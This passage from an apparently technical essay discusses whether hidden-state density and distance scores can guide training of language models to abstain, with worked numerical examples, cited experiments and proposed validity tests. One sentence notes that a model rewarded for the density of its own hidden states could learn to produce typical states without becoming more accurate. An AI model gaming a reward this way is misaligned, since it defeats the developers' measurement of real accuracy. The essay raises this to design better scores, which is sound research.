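Suppose the hidden states of familiar questions have 1,000 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, and a developer sets a distance threshold that flags 5% of these questions. Training then shifts every feature by 0.3 standard deviations. The average squared distance from the original mean rises from 1,000 to 1,090, and the same threshold now flags about 62% of familiar questions. A probe that uses only one of those features would go from flagging 5% to about 9%. The distance accumulates small shifts across all the features, while a probe is affected mainly by shifts along the direction it uses.

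Measurements on real models partly support this. Prasad and colleagues fitted reward probes to the original Gemma, and these worked about as well on the hidden states of the trained one. In TAPS, accuracy training often weakened scores based on the model's own confidence, while the refitted probe was fairly stable.

The closest example of training on density is for reasoning, not abstention. *RLFR* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted a flow-matching model, the same type as GLP, to the hidden states of good solutions to mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, the language model received a small extra reward for hidden states that the flow predicted well, which are roughly those with high density. The flow was repeatedly refitted to the model's latest correct solutions.

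This raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on four mathematics benchmarks to 49.2, compared with 46.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers stopped refitting the flow, the score fell to 46.8, so the density reward helped on these benchmarks only when the flow was refitted as the model changed. Choosing the new reference solutions by correctness worked best, but choosing them by the entropy of the model's predictions, which needs no labels, gave 47.9. The main reward in all these runs still depended on correct answers.

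A developer can avoid some of this by scoring all the training questions before training begins, as Asaria and colleagues did with answer probability. The scores then match the model that produced them, but may no longer describe what the model knows after training. A developer can also score the new model's text with a frozen copy of the original, as Prasad and colleagues did during training. This makes the score harder to manipulate, because the new model can change it only by changing its words. A model rewarded for the density of its own hidden states could learn to produce typical states without becoming more accurate.

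### Tests for a usable density score

Before using a density score to train abstention, a developer should check that it outperforms sequence probability, which needs no reference data and no extra computation once the model has answered. The comparison should include questions without a source text and test each signal alone and both combined, all at the same coverage. On TriviaQA, even distances fitted to correct answers added almost nothing to sequence probability.

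The score should also separate right answers from wrong ones within familiar subjects. Suppose a test has 500 questions about obscure people, of which the model gets 90% wrong, and 500 about famous people, of which it gets 20% wrong. A score that only separates obscure people from famous ones would have an AUROC of 0.85 on the whole test and 0.50 within each group. A model trained on it would refuse the obscure questions, including 50 it can answer, and still give all 100 wrong answers about famous people. A developer can detect this by grouping questions by the popularity of their subjects and computing the AUROC for each group.

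Finally, the score should hold on new tasks. The developer should fit it and choose its threshold on some tasks, then test it unchanged on others, including inputs with harmless changes such as misspellings or a different language. The number of right answers the score would cause the model to withhold on these tests matters as much as the AUROC, because all the distances can grow, pushing right answers past the threshold, without changing the ranking. If the developer plans to use the score after training, they should repeat the test on the trained model.
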